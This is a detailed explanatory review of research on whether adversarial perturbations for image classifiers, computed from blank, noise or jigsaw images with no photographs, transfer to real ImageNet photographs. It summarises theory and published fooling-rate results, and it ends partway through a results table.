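# Do adversarial perturbations made from blank or noise images fool classifiers on real photographs?

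## Perturbations, starting images and two kinds of transfer

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "goldfish" or "fire engine" to pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, calculated to make the classifier give a wrong label. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Most methods compute it from photographs. Others compute it from a blank image, random noise or an artificial pattern, and then add it to ordinary photographs.

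In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) gave a practical reason for making perturbations without photographs. An attacker may have a copy of a network but will rarely have the photographs it was trained on. The method is also of scientific interest, because if a pattern made without photographs changes how a network labels them, it must exploit something in the network that holds from one image to the next.

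### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 227 by 227 pixels, a typical input size, the list has 154,587 entries. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. The last layer has one unit per label, and its outputs are called logits. The classifier outputs the label with the highest logit.

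The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and these are the "confidence" figures in the literature. To push an image towards a label, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose to raise the label's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also be raised by lowering the logits of all the other labels.

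The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels shows which pixels to change to raise that logit. It has one entry for each colour value in the image, giving the rate at which the logit would rise if that value rose slightly. Simonyan and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier, whose logit, w·x + b, is the sum of each colour value times its weight, plus a constant. The gradient of this logit is w for every image. A deep network's logit is not linear, so its gradient changes from one image to another and describes the logit only near the image where it was computed.

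The question arises because a classifier's gradient at a grey rectangle differs from its gradient at a photograph of a dog, so steps that follow the first are not guaranteed to help fool the classifier on the photograph.

### Small steps within a budget

The simplest recipe takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the network's error on an image, keep only the sign of each entry, and move every colour value up or down by the same amount:

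δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here δ is the perturbation, and J is the error, which grows as the network's probability for the correct label y shrinks. The gradient of J with respect to the pixels of image x is ∇ₓ J, and the budget ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value. Each change has little effect alone, but there are about 150,000 of them, and their effects add up because they all push the error in the same direction. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. In one demonstration, changing the colour values by the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a Google network from 2014, gave to an image.

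Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the single step into many. At each step, they compute the gradient at the current image and change each colour value by 1 in the direction it indicates. They then clip any value that is more than ε from the original image, or outside the range 0 to 255, back to the limit. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, or about twelve when ε is 10. To target a particular label, they take steps that raise its probability.

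Most studies of this subject use a budget of 10. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, describe it as a popular choice and write it as 10/255, because many programs rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1. The limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest single change in δ. With a budget of 10, each colour value can move within a band 20 wide, just under 8% of the full range.

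Some methods start with δ at zero, while others fill it with random values within the budget before the first step. A random initial δ is different from a starting image made of noise. Mopuri and Garg, for example, start with random values between −10 and +10 and feed them to the network by themselves, so their starting image is blank and only the perturbation is noisy.

### Perturbations for one image, universal perturbations and fooling images

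The recipes above produce a perturbation for one image, and the computation starts over for the next photograph. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) call this per-instance generation in their survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*.

A universal perturbation is a single δ meant to change the label of most images it is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed theirs by going through 10,000 training photographs several times. Whenever the current δ failed to change a photograph's label, they computed the smallest addition that would, added it to δ, and brought δ back within the budget. With a budget of 10, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new photographs, depending on the network. On GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 photographs (one for every two labels) changed the labels of more than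 30% of new ones.

A fooling image is a whole picture, whereas a perturbation is a change to one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that look like static or abstract patterns to a person but that a network labels as a familiar object with 99.99% confidence. The difference between such an image and its starting image could be called a perturbation, but the method doesn't limit how much any pixel can change, so the difference need not be small. A network that confidently labels static as a lion when it is shown on its own may well still recognize a bus in a photograph with a faint copy of that static added.

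Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial perturbations of single images in 2013. In December 2014, Nguyen's group published the fooling images and Goodfellow's group published the one-step method. Universal perturbations computed from photographs followed in October 2016. In July 2017, Mopuri and Garg published the first photograph-free method, which computes a universal perturbation by increasing activations throughout the network.

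### The usual photographs and the usual networks

Nearly every number in this literature comes from one collection, ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they gathered pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to check them against 1,000 labels. The version in general use has 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs (50 for each label) and 100,000 test photographs. The organisers keep the test labels hidden, which is presumably why researchers usually report results on the validation photographs, where one percentage point is 500 pictures. The labels include 120 breeds of dog, so a switch from one terrier to another counts as a changed label.

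The networks are just as standard. Most studies use AlexNet (2012), VGG-16 and VGG-19 (2014), GoogLeNet (2014) and ResNet-152 (2015), where the numbers in the names count layers. CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, is also common. The early networks are weak. The copy of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues used mislabelled 42.6% of unaltered photographs. Yet *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) still runs its main comparison on these five, because earlier photograph-free methods did. It adds four others, the newest from 2019. Almost everything known about perturbations made without photographs therefore comes from tests on classifiers from the 2010s.

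### What "blank" means

Designers usually subtract the average of the training photographs from a network's inputs, so that the inputs centre on zero. A zero input to such a network therefore corresponds to that average rather than to a black picture. Converted back to colours, it is a flat, middling tone if the designer subtracted one average colour, or a nearly featureless blur if the designer subtracted an average image pixel by pixel. Simonyan and colleagues started from this zero image and added the average back at the end. In their gradient-based experiments, Nguyen and colleagues started from the ImageNet average plus a little noise.

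White, black and random flat-colour images look equally blank to a person, but they are different inputs to a classifier. After the subtraction, a white image becomes a list of large positive numbers and a black one a list of large negative numbers. A method that clips colour values to between 0 and 255, as Kurakin's does, can also only darken a white image and only brighten a black one, so a pattern that needs both changes can't form on either. A mid-tone image can be both darkened and brightened. The results for "white images" in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) therefore don't automatically carry over to a method that starts from zero.

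"Noise" is hardly more precise. It can mean random values drawn uniformly from 0 to 255, which Nguyen's group used to start some of its fooling images, or Gaussian noise, whose values cluster around an average. With Gaussian noise, the result may depend on how widely the values spread.

### The question in symbols

A classifier gives each image x a label f(x). A researcher takes a starting image z and looks for a perturbation δ, within the budget, such that f(z + δ), or an intermediate value the network computes, has a chosen property. The researcher then adds the same δ to a large set of photographs and measures the share of photographs x for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x).

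The property has to be left unspecified because there is no obvious choice for a blank image. An attack on a photograph of a goldfish can aim to make the error large because the photograph has a correct label, but a grey rectangle has none. An attack on the rectangle can instead push it away from whatever label the network gives it, raise the logit of a label picked in advance, or raise activations in every layer. None of these goals involves photographs. Lee and colleagues make this gap clear by stating the aim of an attack in terms of photographs and the quantity that earlier photograph-free methods optimise in terms of noise plus δ. Only a test on photographs can show whether optimising that quantity achieves the aim.

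Papers usually call such methods "data-free" or "data-independent". Zhang and colleagues (2020) list their own method as data-free, although they compute the perturbation on photographs from COCO, another public collection. By "data" they mean only the photographs that the network was trained on. "Photograph-free" is a stricter term because it excludes methods that use any photographs.

The fooling rate is the share of test images for which adding δ changes the predicted label. The targeted fooling rate is the share for which adding δ changes the predicted label to one label chosen in advance.

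A perturbation with no chosen target may still cause a classifier to give most images the same label, called the dominant label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a diagram for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each label to the label that most of its photographs received after the perturbation. The arrows converged on a handful of labels.

The same group compared a universal perturbation with random patterns of equal overall size. The universal perturbation changed the labels of 85% of the validation photographs and the random patterns changed 10%, so a low fooling rate may be due almost entirely to added noise.

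### Image transfer and model transfer

A perturbation transfers when it works on an image or a network other than the one it was computed on. Papers use the same word for both cases. Mopuri and Garg do so in one sentence, then discuss a further case, where the network has the same design but was trained on a different set of photographs. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between transfer across data, domains, models and tasks.

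Image transfer means that a perturbation computed on one starting image also works on other images, with the same classifier. Model transfer means that a perturbation computed on one classifier also works on another. In attack papers that claim better "transferability", the term very often refers to model transfer, because an attacker may not have access to the classifier under attack. Attacks without that access are called "black-box", and attacks with it are called "white-box". The question about blank and noise images concerns image transfer, so it can be studied with a single classifier.

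A perturbation can transfer well to new images while almost never producing its intended label on a new classifier. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues used COCO photographs and VGG-19 to compute a perturbation meant to make any image be classified as a sea lion. When they added it to ImageNet photographs, VGG-19 labelled 75.6% of them as sea lions. GoogLeNet labelled only 0.02% as sea lions, though its label for 39.8% changed to something else. Judging the perturbation only by GoogLeNet's sea lion rate would miss how well it transferred to new images.

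Researchers disagree about how much image transfer to expect. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that perturbations generalise from one clean image to another because a perturbation's direction matters more than the image it starts from. Huang and colleagues write that a perturbation made for one image cannot transfer to others, because it is tailored to that image, while universal perturbations transfer by design.

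A perturbation computed on a blank image doesn't quite fit either description. It comes from a single image, like the tailored kind, but that image contains no object for the pattern to depend on. One could argue that this makes it transfer better, or equally that it transfers worse because the gradient at an empty image carries no information about how the network responds to an object.

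## What theory predicts

In a linear classifier, a perturbation has the same effect on every image, so a pattern computed on a blank image transfers perfectly to photographs. Deep networks are not linear, yet one pattern can still fool a network on many photographs. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this, with different implications for patterns computed on a blank image.

### A linear classifier

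Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "goldfish" and "bus", and computes a single score, s(x) = w·x + b. A positive score means goldfish and a negative score means bus. Adding a perturbation to the image gives

s(x + δ) = w·(x + δ) + b = s(x) + w·δ

The gain, w·δ, does not depend on the image x, so it is the same for a blank grey image, a noise image and a photograph.

To get the largest gain within the budget, an attacker moves every colour value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that δ = ε · sign(w). Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the gain is then ε·m·n, where n is the number of colour values and m is the average absolute weight. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so if m is 0.001 and ε is 10/255, the gain is about 5.9. The classifier would then label a bus photograph with a score of −4 as a goldfish, because its score rises to 1.9, but would still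 label one with a score of −8 as a bus, because its score only rises to −2.1.

A photograph's margin is the distance between its score and zero. Even a perturbation that transfers perfectly flips only the bus photographs with margins below 5.9, so its fooling rate can still be low. Random noise does far worse, because moving each colour value up or down by ε at random typically gains only about ε·m·√n, or 0.015 (assuming weights of similar size).

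A perturbation that pushes photographs toward the label "goldfish" also pushes goldfish photographs further into that label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that, for this reason, one perturbation can fool a two-label linear classifier on only half of the photographs if the labels are equally common. Subtracting the perturbation instead of adding it fools the classifier on the other half.

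Even a linear classifier can have a dominant label. With 1,000 labels, each label has its own weights, so δ adds an amount to each logit that depends on the label but not on the image. If the attacker keeps enlarging δ, the classifier eventually gives every photograph the label whose logit receives the largest addition.

In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (2015) tested this with a linear classifier he trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. To make the classifier label a photograph "goldfish", he added a fraction of its goldfish weights to the photograph. The same method worked on random noise. When he forced the weights to be smaller during training, he had to change the pictures more visibly to fool the classifier, as expected from the formula ε·m·n.

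Karpathy's best linear classifier labelled only about 3% of photographs correctly. Useful classifiers need nonlinear steps, and these steps make the gain depend on the image.

### Units that switch off

In most image networks, a unit computes a weighted sum, z, and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

If a first-layer unit has a z of 0 on a blank image, a perturbation that adds 5 to z raises the unit's output from 0 to 5. On a photograph where the unit's z is −8, the same perturbation raises z only to −3, so the output stays at 0. The output would rise by 2 on a photograph where z is −3, and by the full 5 on one where z is already positive.

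The opposite can happen too. Suppose z is −6 on the blank image, so adding 5 leaves the unit off. On a photograph where z is 1, adding 5 raises the output from 1 to 6. If the next layer gives this unit a negative weight, the rise lowers the logit that the attacker wanted to raise. The gradient at the blank image doesn't reflect this effect because the unit is inactive there.

For a network with three layers, the gradients of the logits at an image x are the rows of

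W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁

Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the layers' weights, and D₁(x) and D₂(x) are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is active on x and a 0 for every other unit. The weights are the same for every image, but the active units vary. On an all-zero image, each first-layer z equals that unit's constant, so the constants alone determine which first-layer units are active. A photograph activates a different set of units, which changes the gradient.

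Continuing the goldfish example, suppose the gradient at a photograph has entries of the same average size as the gradient at the blank image, and stays constant over the small step. If the two gradients have the same sign for a share p of the colour values, and large entries agree no more often than small ones, the gain on the photograph is (2p − 1) × 5.9. At 50% agreement the gain is zero. At 60% it is 1.2, which is nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise but too small to overcome a margin of 4. That would take 84% agreement. A pattern made from a blank image could therefore do much better than noise and still fail on most photographs.

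Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every point on a straight line between two images where the network switches from one linear formula to another. They applied it to lines from a black image to photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. On average, a line crossed about 2,600 linear pieces in their smallest network and 14,100 in their largest. The gradient is constant within each piece, but the number of pieces doesn't measure how much the gradient differs between the two ends of the line. A new piece begins whenever a single unit switches, and one unit among thousands may hardly change the gradient.

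### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for the simple derivation to apply to them too. Designers choose units such as max(0, z) because networks built from nearly linear parts are easier to train. As evidence, they took a handwritten 4, moved it along the sign of the gradient and plotted the ten logits. The plots were made up of straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

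On this view, a perturbation needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient of the error, but it doesn't have to match the gradient closely. Many patterns meet these conditions, and one made from a blank image could easily do so.

In an appendix to their paper, they tested "rubbish class" inputs, which a person would say belong to none of the labels. They fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 50%. The network erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. A linear classifier erred on 59.8%, and a classifier whose units respond only near particular points in image space made no errors.

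Their explanation is that a linear model gives more extreme logits the further an input lies from the training data. Strong noise lies far from that data, while a blank image, after the average is subtracted, lies at the centre, where a linear classifier's logits are just its bias terms. A linear classifier has the same gradient at both points, so perturbations made from noise and from blank images should work equally well. In a deep network they may not, because noise and a blank image activate different units.

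Goodfellow and colleagues also took one gradient step from noise towards a chosen label. On CIFAR-10, the step produced that label 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They expected lower rates with more labels, since a step might accidentally raise the wrong logit. The experiment shows that a gradient computed at noise can control the label of that noise. They didn't add the steps to photographs, so it doesn't show whether the steps would also work there.

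Even without a step, the networks labelled noise very unevenly. The digit network labelled 45.3% of its errors as 5 and none as 8, and the CIFAR-10 network labelled 49.7% of its errors as frogs. Noise is therefore not a neutral starting image. On CIFAR-10, a method that pushes noise away from its current label would mostly push it away from "frog", which gives little information about how to move a photograph of a ship.

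Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the assumption of local linearity and rejected it. They drew lines from test images to versions that the one-step method had altered enough to change the label. If the network were linear over such a small step, each line would stay within one linear piece. Instead, the lines crossed many pieces, typically more than lines in random directions did, and the gradients along them differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. The original gradient must still have been somewhat useful, since the one-step method changed the labels. But if the gradient changes this much within a small step from a photograph, there is little reason to expect a gradient computed at a blank image to hold all the way to a photograph.

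Local linearity is also not enough for the argument, because it means only that the gradient stays roughly constant near one image. For a perturbation to work on many images, the gradients at those images must also resemble one another. A network could be perfectly linear around each photograph and still have unrelated gradients at different ones. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues similarly list local linearity as one explanation of single-image perturbations that doesn't easily extend to universal ones.

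### Perturbations computed from the weights alone

If deep networks are nearly linear, it should be possible to compute a useful perturbation from the weights while ignoring which units are active. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues did this in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), using a modified copy of a trained network. They removed the max(0, z) step from every unit and replaced each operation that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values with one that averages them. In the three-layer formula, this means treating every unit as active. The copy is a linear function, Ux + b, with one row of U for each label, so its gradient is the same at every image. They computed U using a random input, but a blank one would have given the same U.

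The perturbation for label j is

δⱼ = ε · sign(ū − uⱼ)

where uⱼ is the row for label j and ū is the average of all the other rows. It lowers the logit of label j relative to the average of the rest. The method produces one perturbation per label, and the attacker adds the one that matches the photograph's correct label. That makes the task easier than fooling a network with a single universal perturbation, because the attacker has to know what is in the photograph.

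With a budget of 10 on ImageNet, the perturbations fooled the networks used to make them on 34% to 52% of photographs, compared with 8% to 10% for random perturbations.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much each simplification weakened the attack. They started with a version that uses the real gradient at each photograph and pushes the photograph toward the nearest rival label. They then replaced the nearest rival with the average of all other labels, and finally replaced the real network with the linear copy.

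| Pictures and network | Real gradient, nearest rival | Real gradient, average rival | Linear copy, average rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers | 97.47% | 81.45% | 87.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 97.45% | 83.89% | 51.75% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.43% | 96.23% | 46.00% |

On VGG-16, moving to the linear copy lowered the fooling rate by 50 percentage points. This drop is the best available estimate of how much switching units reduce the rate, although it also includes the effect of replacing the largest-value operations. The remaining rate is still several times that for random noise, so the weights alone hold a good deal of information about how to fool the network. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-10 and absent on digits. Network depth may explain the difference, but the images and budgets also differed.

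The fooling rate varied widely between labels. On VGG-16, it was below 20% for 77 labels and above 80% for 37. Perturbations computed from ResNet-50's weights fooled VGG-16 on 48.1% of photographs, but ResNet-50 itself on only 33.8%. This is hard to explain if the linear copy captures what is particular to a network. It fits better with a suggestion by Goodfellow and colleagues that different networks learn similar weights because they train on the same task.

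Gupta and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between labels are largely linear, but their own test only partly supports this. For the digit network, they collected points on the boundary between pairs of labels and fitted a flat surface to each set. The fit was good (an R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 boundaries.

A real attack from a blank image would use the units active on that image, whereas the linear copy treats every unit as active. The resulting perturbation could work better or worse on photographs than one made from the linear copy.

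### Curved boundaries

Another explanation starts from the decision boundary between two labels, the set of images for which both labels have the same logit. The smallest perturbation that moves a photograph to this boundary is perpendicular to it, so the perturbation's direction gives the boundary's orientation near that photograph.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) computed these directions for validation photographs on CaffeNet and found that most of them lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important shared directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of other photographs, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random pattern of the same overall size.

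In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a theorem based on this observation. They assumed that the classifier's boundary is flat near each photograph and that the directions perpendicular to it lie close to an m-dimensional space. Under these assumptions, some perturbation about √m times as long as the distance to the boundary changes most labels when it is either added or subtracted. For random noise the factor is √n, where n is the number of input dimensions. A linear classifier with 1,000 labels has an m of at most 999, so the two factors are about 32 and 388, ignoring constants. In deep networks, however, m usually exceeds the number of labels. The theorem's bound is then much larger than the perturbations that work in practice, so they concluded that flat boundaries could not be the whole explanation.

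Their second theorem involves the curvature of the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had defined this curvature in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits in the region on one side of the boundary and touches the boundary at a given point. A smaller ball means stronger curvature.

A two-dimensional example shows why curvature helps an attacker. A photograph at a distance of 1 from a flat boundary never crosses it by moving parallel to it. If the boundary is instead a circle of radius 5 around the photograph's region, a photograph at a distance of 1 from the circle is 4 from the centre. Moving the photograph sideways by 3 in either direction then brings it to the circle, because 3² + 4² = 5².

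The theorem assumes that a set of directions exists along which the boundary bends around nearly every photograph in this way. If the curvature is at least κ along most directions in a space of m dimensions, then a random vector from that space changes most labels once its length reaches about

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

in units of the distance to the boundary. The stronger the curvature, the smaller the perturbation needs to be.

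To test this, they used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs to find the most strongly curved directions in LeNet, a small network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled it on nearly 85% of new photographs. Their earlier algorithm needed at least 2,000 photographs to do about as well. On CaffeNet, universal perturbations from the earlier algorithm also lay along strongly curved directions, although that algorithm does not use curvature.

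Both theorems are about boundaries near photographs and don't cover what the network computes near a blank image. A perturbation from a blank image would work if it happened to fall within the shared curved directions, but the theorems give no reason to expect this.

### Directions that belong to labels

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, repeated the curvature calculation for each label. For "frog", they found the directions along which the boundary between frogs and everything else curves most, moved photographs along each direction and recorded the frog logit. One direction in a CIFAR-10 network looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, and adding enough of it made the network classify photographs as frogs almost regardless of what they showed.

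The frog logit followed almost the same curve for most photographs, only shifted up or down. Jetley and colleagues write this as

F(x) ≈ G(a) + H(rest of x)

where F is the logit and a is the amount of the striped pattern already in the image. Moving a distance t along the direction changes the logit by G(a + t) − G(a). This is a weaker version of the linear classifier's property, since the gain depends on the image only through a. A blank image has an a of 0 after the subtraction of the average, so a photograph with little of the pattern in it should gain about as much as the blank image does. A related view treats the photograph as noise laid over the perturbation.

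They also showed that networks rely on these directions for ordinary classification. When they reduced images to their components along a relatively small number of strongly curved directions, the networks often kept most of their accuracy. The least curved directions were of little use for classification, and much of the perturbation produced by standard attacks lay along the curved ones.

Defences that discard such directions therefore also discard useful information. Shrinking pictures to 100 by 100 pixels and enlarging them again cut the success rate of ready-made single-image perturbations against AlexNet from 100% to about 42%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean photographs from 57.8% to 48.1%. Making the same perturbations ten times stronger brought their success rate back up to 88%.

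This explanation gives the best reason of the three to expect that starting from a blank image will work. If a network labels pictures by adding up simple responses to patterns such as the stripes, those responses should also occur on a blank image. But Jetley and colleagues found their directions by averaging over photographs, which favours directions the photographs share. An attacker who starts from a blank image doesn't do this averaging and may find directions that raise the frog logit only when the image is blank.

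Along the striped direction, G is roughly symmetrical around a low point, so both adding and subtracting the perturbation raise the frog logit. In a linear classifier, they would have opposite effects. If the low point is close to a = 0, the curve is almost level at the blank image, and the gradient there has almost no component in the striped direction. A method that starts with δ at zero could then miss one of the most effective directions. A method that first fills δ with random values would start slightly away from the low point, where the curve has some slope.

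## Experiments that change only the starting image

Theoretical arguments conflict on whether a blank starting image should work. The most direct test is to change only the starting images, keeping the classifier, algorithm and budget the same, and add the resulting perturbations to photographs. Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this with white images, Gaussian noise and four collections of photographs. They tried to make a universal perturbation that produces one label chosen in advance, which is a hard goal.

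### The loss and the update loop

In the main comparison the network was VGG-19 and the chosen label was "sea lion". For each starting image z, Zhang and colleagues minimised the loss

L = max(r − s, −κ)

where s is the sea lion logit for z + δ, r is the highest logit among the other 999 labels, and κ is 10. If sea lion scores 3 and its strongest rival scores 9, the loss is 6. The loss falls as the sea lion logit rises, and it stops falling once sea lion leads by 10. From then on that image has no effect on δ, and only the images with a smaller lead determine how δ changes.

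They treated r as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so each step was computed only to raise the sea lion logit, not to lower the others. Computing the steps to lower r as well raised the targeted fooling rate on VGG-19 from 72.3% to 75.5%, a far smaller effect than that of the starting images.

The loop begins with δ at zero. Each round draws 32 starting images at random, adds δ to each, and averages the gradients of the loss with respect to δ. Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step size to recent gradients, then updates δ. Finally, the loop rescales δ so that its largest entry equals the budget of 10. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds because further rounds helped very little.

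### White images, noise and photographs

The VGG-19 results come partly from the main paper and partly from its supplement. *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*, by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, discusses the white and noise images. In every row, they used VGG-19 both to make the pattern and to test it.

| Starting images | Fooling rate | Targeted fooling rate |
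|---|---|---|
| White | 37.0% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.5% | 0.0% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 92.7% | 72.3% |
| VOC (everyday objects) | 92.5% | 74.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 92.8% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet (the network's training photographs) | 92.8% | 74.8% |

VGG-19 classified roughly three in four photographs as sea lions when the pattern was made from any of the four collections, but almost none when it was made from white images or noise. The 0.1% rate for white images may not be an effect of the pattern, because 0.1% of ImageNet's validation photographs do show sea lions.

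Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that random values within the same perturbation budget changed VGG-19's label for 8.4% of photographs. The white-start and noise-start patterns changed about four times as many, so some of their effect did transfer to photographs, although the sea lion label did not.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two patterns on four other networks, but those results mix image transfer with model transfer. Oddly, the noise-start pattern changed AlexNet's label for 76.1% of photographs, more than twice its rate on VGG-19. A pattern made for VGG-19 from COCO photographs changed AlexNet's label for only 53.7%. If read as a measure of image transfer, the AlexNet results would suggest that noise is the better starting image.

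Zhang and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of misclassified images, which would include photographs that the network gets wrong without a perturbation. They probably counted changed labels instead, as other researchers do. Their white-start pattern has a rate of 27.9% on GoogLeNet, which is lower than the share of unperturbed photographs, about 30%, that Mopuri and colleagues' copy of GoogLeNet mislabelled.

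### Why the sea lion got lost

Zhang and colleagues then fed the patterns to VGG-19 by themselves. The white-start pattern's highest logit was for sea lion, and the pattern looked similar to those made from photographs. The optimisation had therefore worked, but only on an empty background. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pattern's sea lion features are not robust to the influence of images, which is reasonable because the pattern was optimised without a photograph behind it.

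The loss probably makes this worse. All 32 white images in a batch are identical, so the loop is working on a single image. Once the sea lion logit leads by 10 on that image, the loss is flat and the pattern stops improving. A photograph of a fire engine has a high "fire engine" logit, and the optimisation never had to raise the sea lion logit above it. When the starting images are photographs, sea lion is nearly always still behind on some of the batch, so the pattern keeps getting stronger.

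Clipping probably isn't the cause, because the published loop has no step that keeps the sum of image and δ between 0 and 255. Such a step can make white a difficult starting image.

The noise-start pattern failed differently. VGG-19's highest logit for the pattern alone was "zebra", which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the pattern's stripes. They don't report whether VGG-19 classified noise plus the pattern as a sea lion, which was the goal of the optimisation. Either the pattern works only when added to noise, or the optimisation itself failed. They also don't report the spread of the noise values, and noise with a smaller spread might have worked better.

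This failure conflicts with a literal reading of the paper's own claim that photographs behave "like noise" to a universal perturbation, which suggests that actual noise would work as a starting image. Zhang and colleagues argue for that claim, and for the claim that the perturbation consists of strong features, from correlations between logits. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that one set of photographs is about as good a background as another.

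### Which photographs, and how many

Averaged over eight target labels, the targeted fooling rate on VGG-19 was 71.6% with ImageNet photographs, 68.8% with either COCO or VOC, and 64.5% with Places365. Most of the gap between ImageNet and Places365 comes from the label "fig", for which the rates were 74.4% and 24.3%. Without that label, the two averages are within about one percentage point of each other.

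Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images in 100 classes, and got a similar result. On three of the four networks they tried, all three substitute collections gave slightly higher average targeted rates than the training images. So an attacker gains little from having the network's own training images, at least with this algorithm.

The number of photographs matters more. For VGG-16, they varied it from ten to the whole collection:

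| Number of photographs | ImageNet: fooling rate | ImageNet: targeted | Places365: fooling rate | Places365: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.1% | 66.0% | 41.9% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 92.3% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 81.6% | 92.8% | 81.7% |
| All | 93.6% | 82.6% | 93.2% | 83.5% |

Starting from ten scene photographs worked about as poorly as starting from white images. This control shows that using real photographs does not guarantee success. A pattern fitted to a few scenes can depend on those scenes, just as a pattern fitted to white images can depend on their being white.

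Ten ImageNet photographs did far better, even though they can show at most ten of the 1,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is gone by 1,000 photographs. The network's training on ImageNet may contribute, but the table reports only one result for each size, and with ten photographs the result could depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

### The cosine loss and jigsaw images

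A year later, the group gave up the target and tried to change labels to anything at all. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, used a loss that compares the network's logits before and after the perturbation:

L = cos(ℓ(z), ℓ(z + δ))

Here ℓ(z) is the list of 1,000 logits for image z. The cosine of two lists a and b is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when one is a negative multiple of the other. Suppose a network with two labels gives a photograph logits of 10 for "bus" and 2 for "goldfish", and a perturbation swaps them. The cosine falls from 1 to 0.38. Halving both logits would leave it at 1, so δ can't lower the loss just by shrinking all the logits by the same factor.

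A grey rectangle has no correct label, but this loss doesn't need one because it uses the network's own response to the starting image as the reference. It therefore works the same way on blank images, noise and photographs.

The loop is otherwise close to the 2020 one, except that it clips each entry of δ to the budget instead of rescaling the whole pattern. The published loop starts with δ at zero, where the two lists of logits are identical, the cosine is at its maximum and the gradient is exactly zero. Presumably, tiny rounding errors move δ away from zero. One run takes about a minute on a single graphics processor.

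As a substitute for photographs, Zhang and colleagues wanted artificial images that, like natural ones, mix coarse and fine detail and have mostly similar colours in neighbouring pixels. They used jigsaw images, which are patchworks of smooth pieces. A jigsaw's "frequency" is how often the colour changes across the picture, so a high-frequency jigsaw has many small pieces. In one version every jigsaw has the same frequency, and in the other the frequency varies at random.

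Other researchers adapted this idea in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026), a paper about protecting pictures from AI editing. Their program generates random puzzles, blurs the edges between the pieces by averaging neighbouring pixels, and moves from simple puzzles to complex ones as the optimisation proceeds.

The table shows the fooling rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on ImageNet's validation photographs. In the last row, the starting images are ImageNet's training photographs.

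| Starting images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 82.6% | 40.3% | 72.3% | 64.4% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
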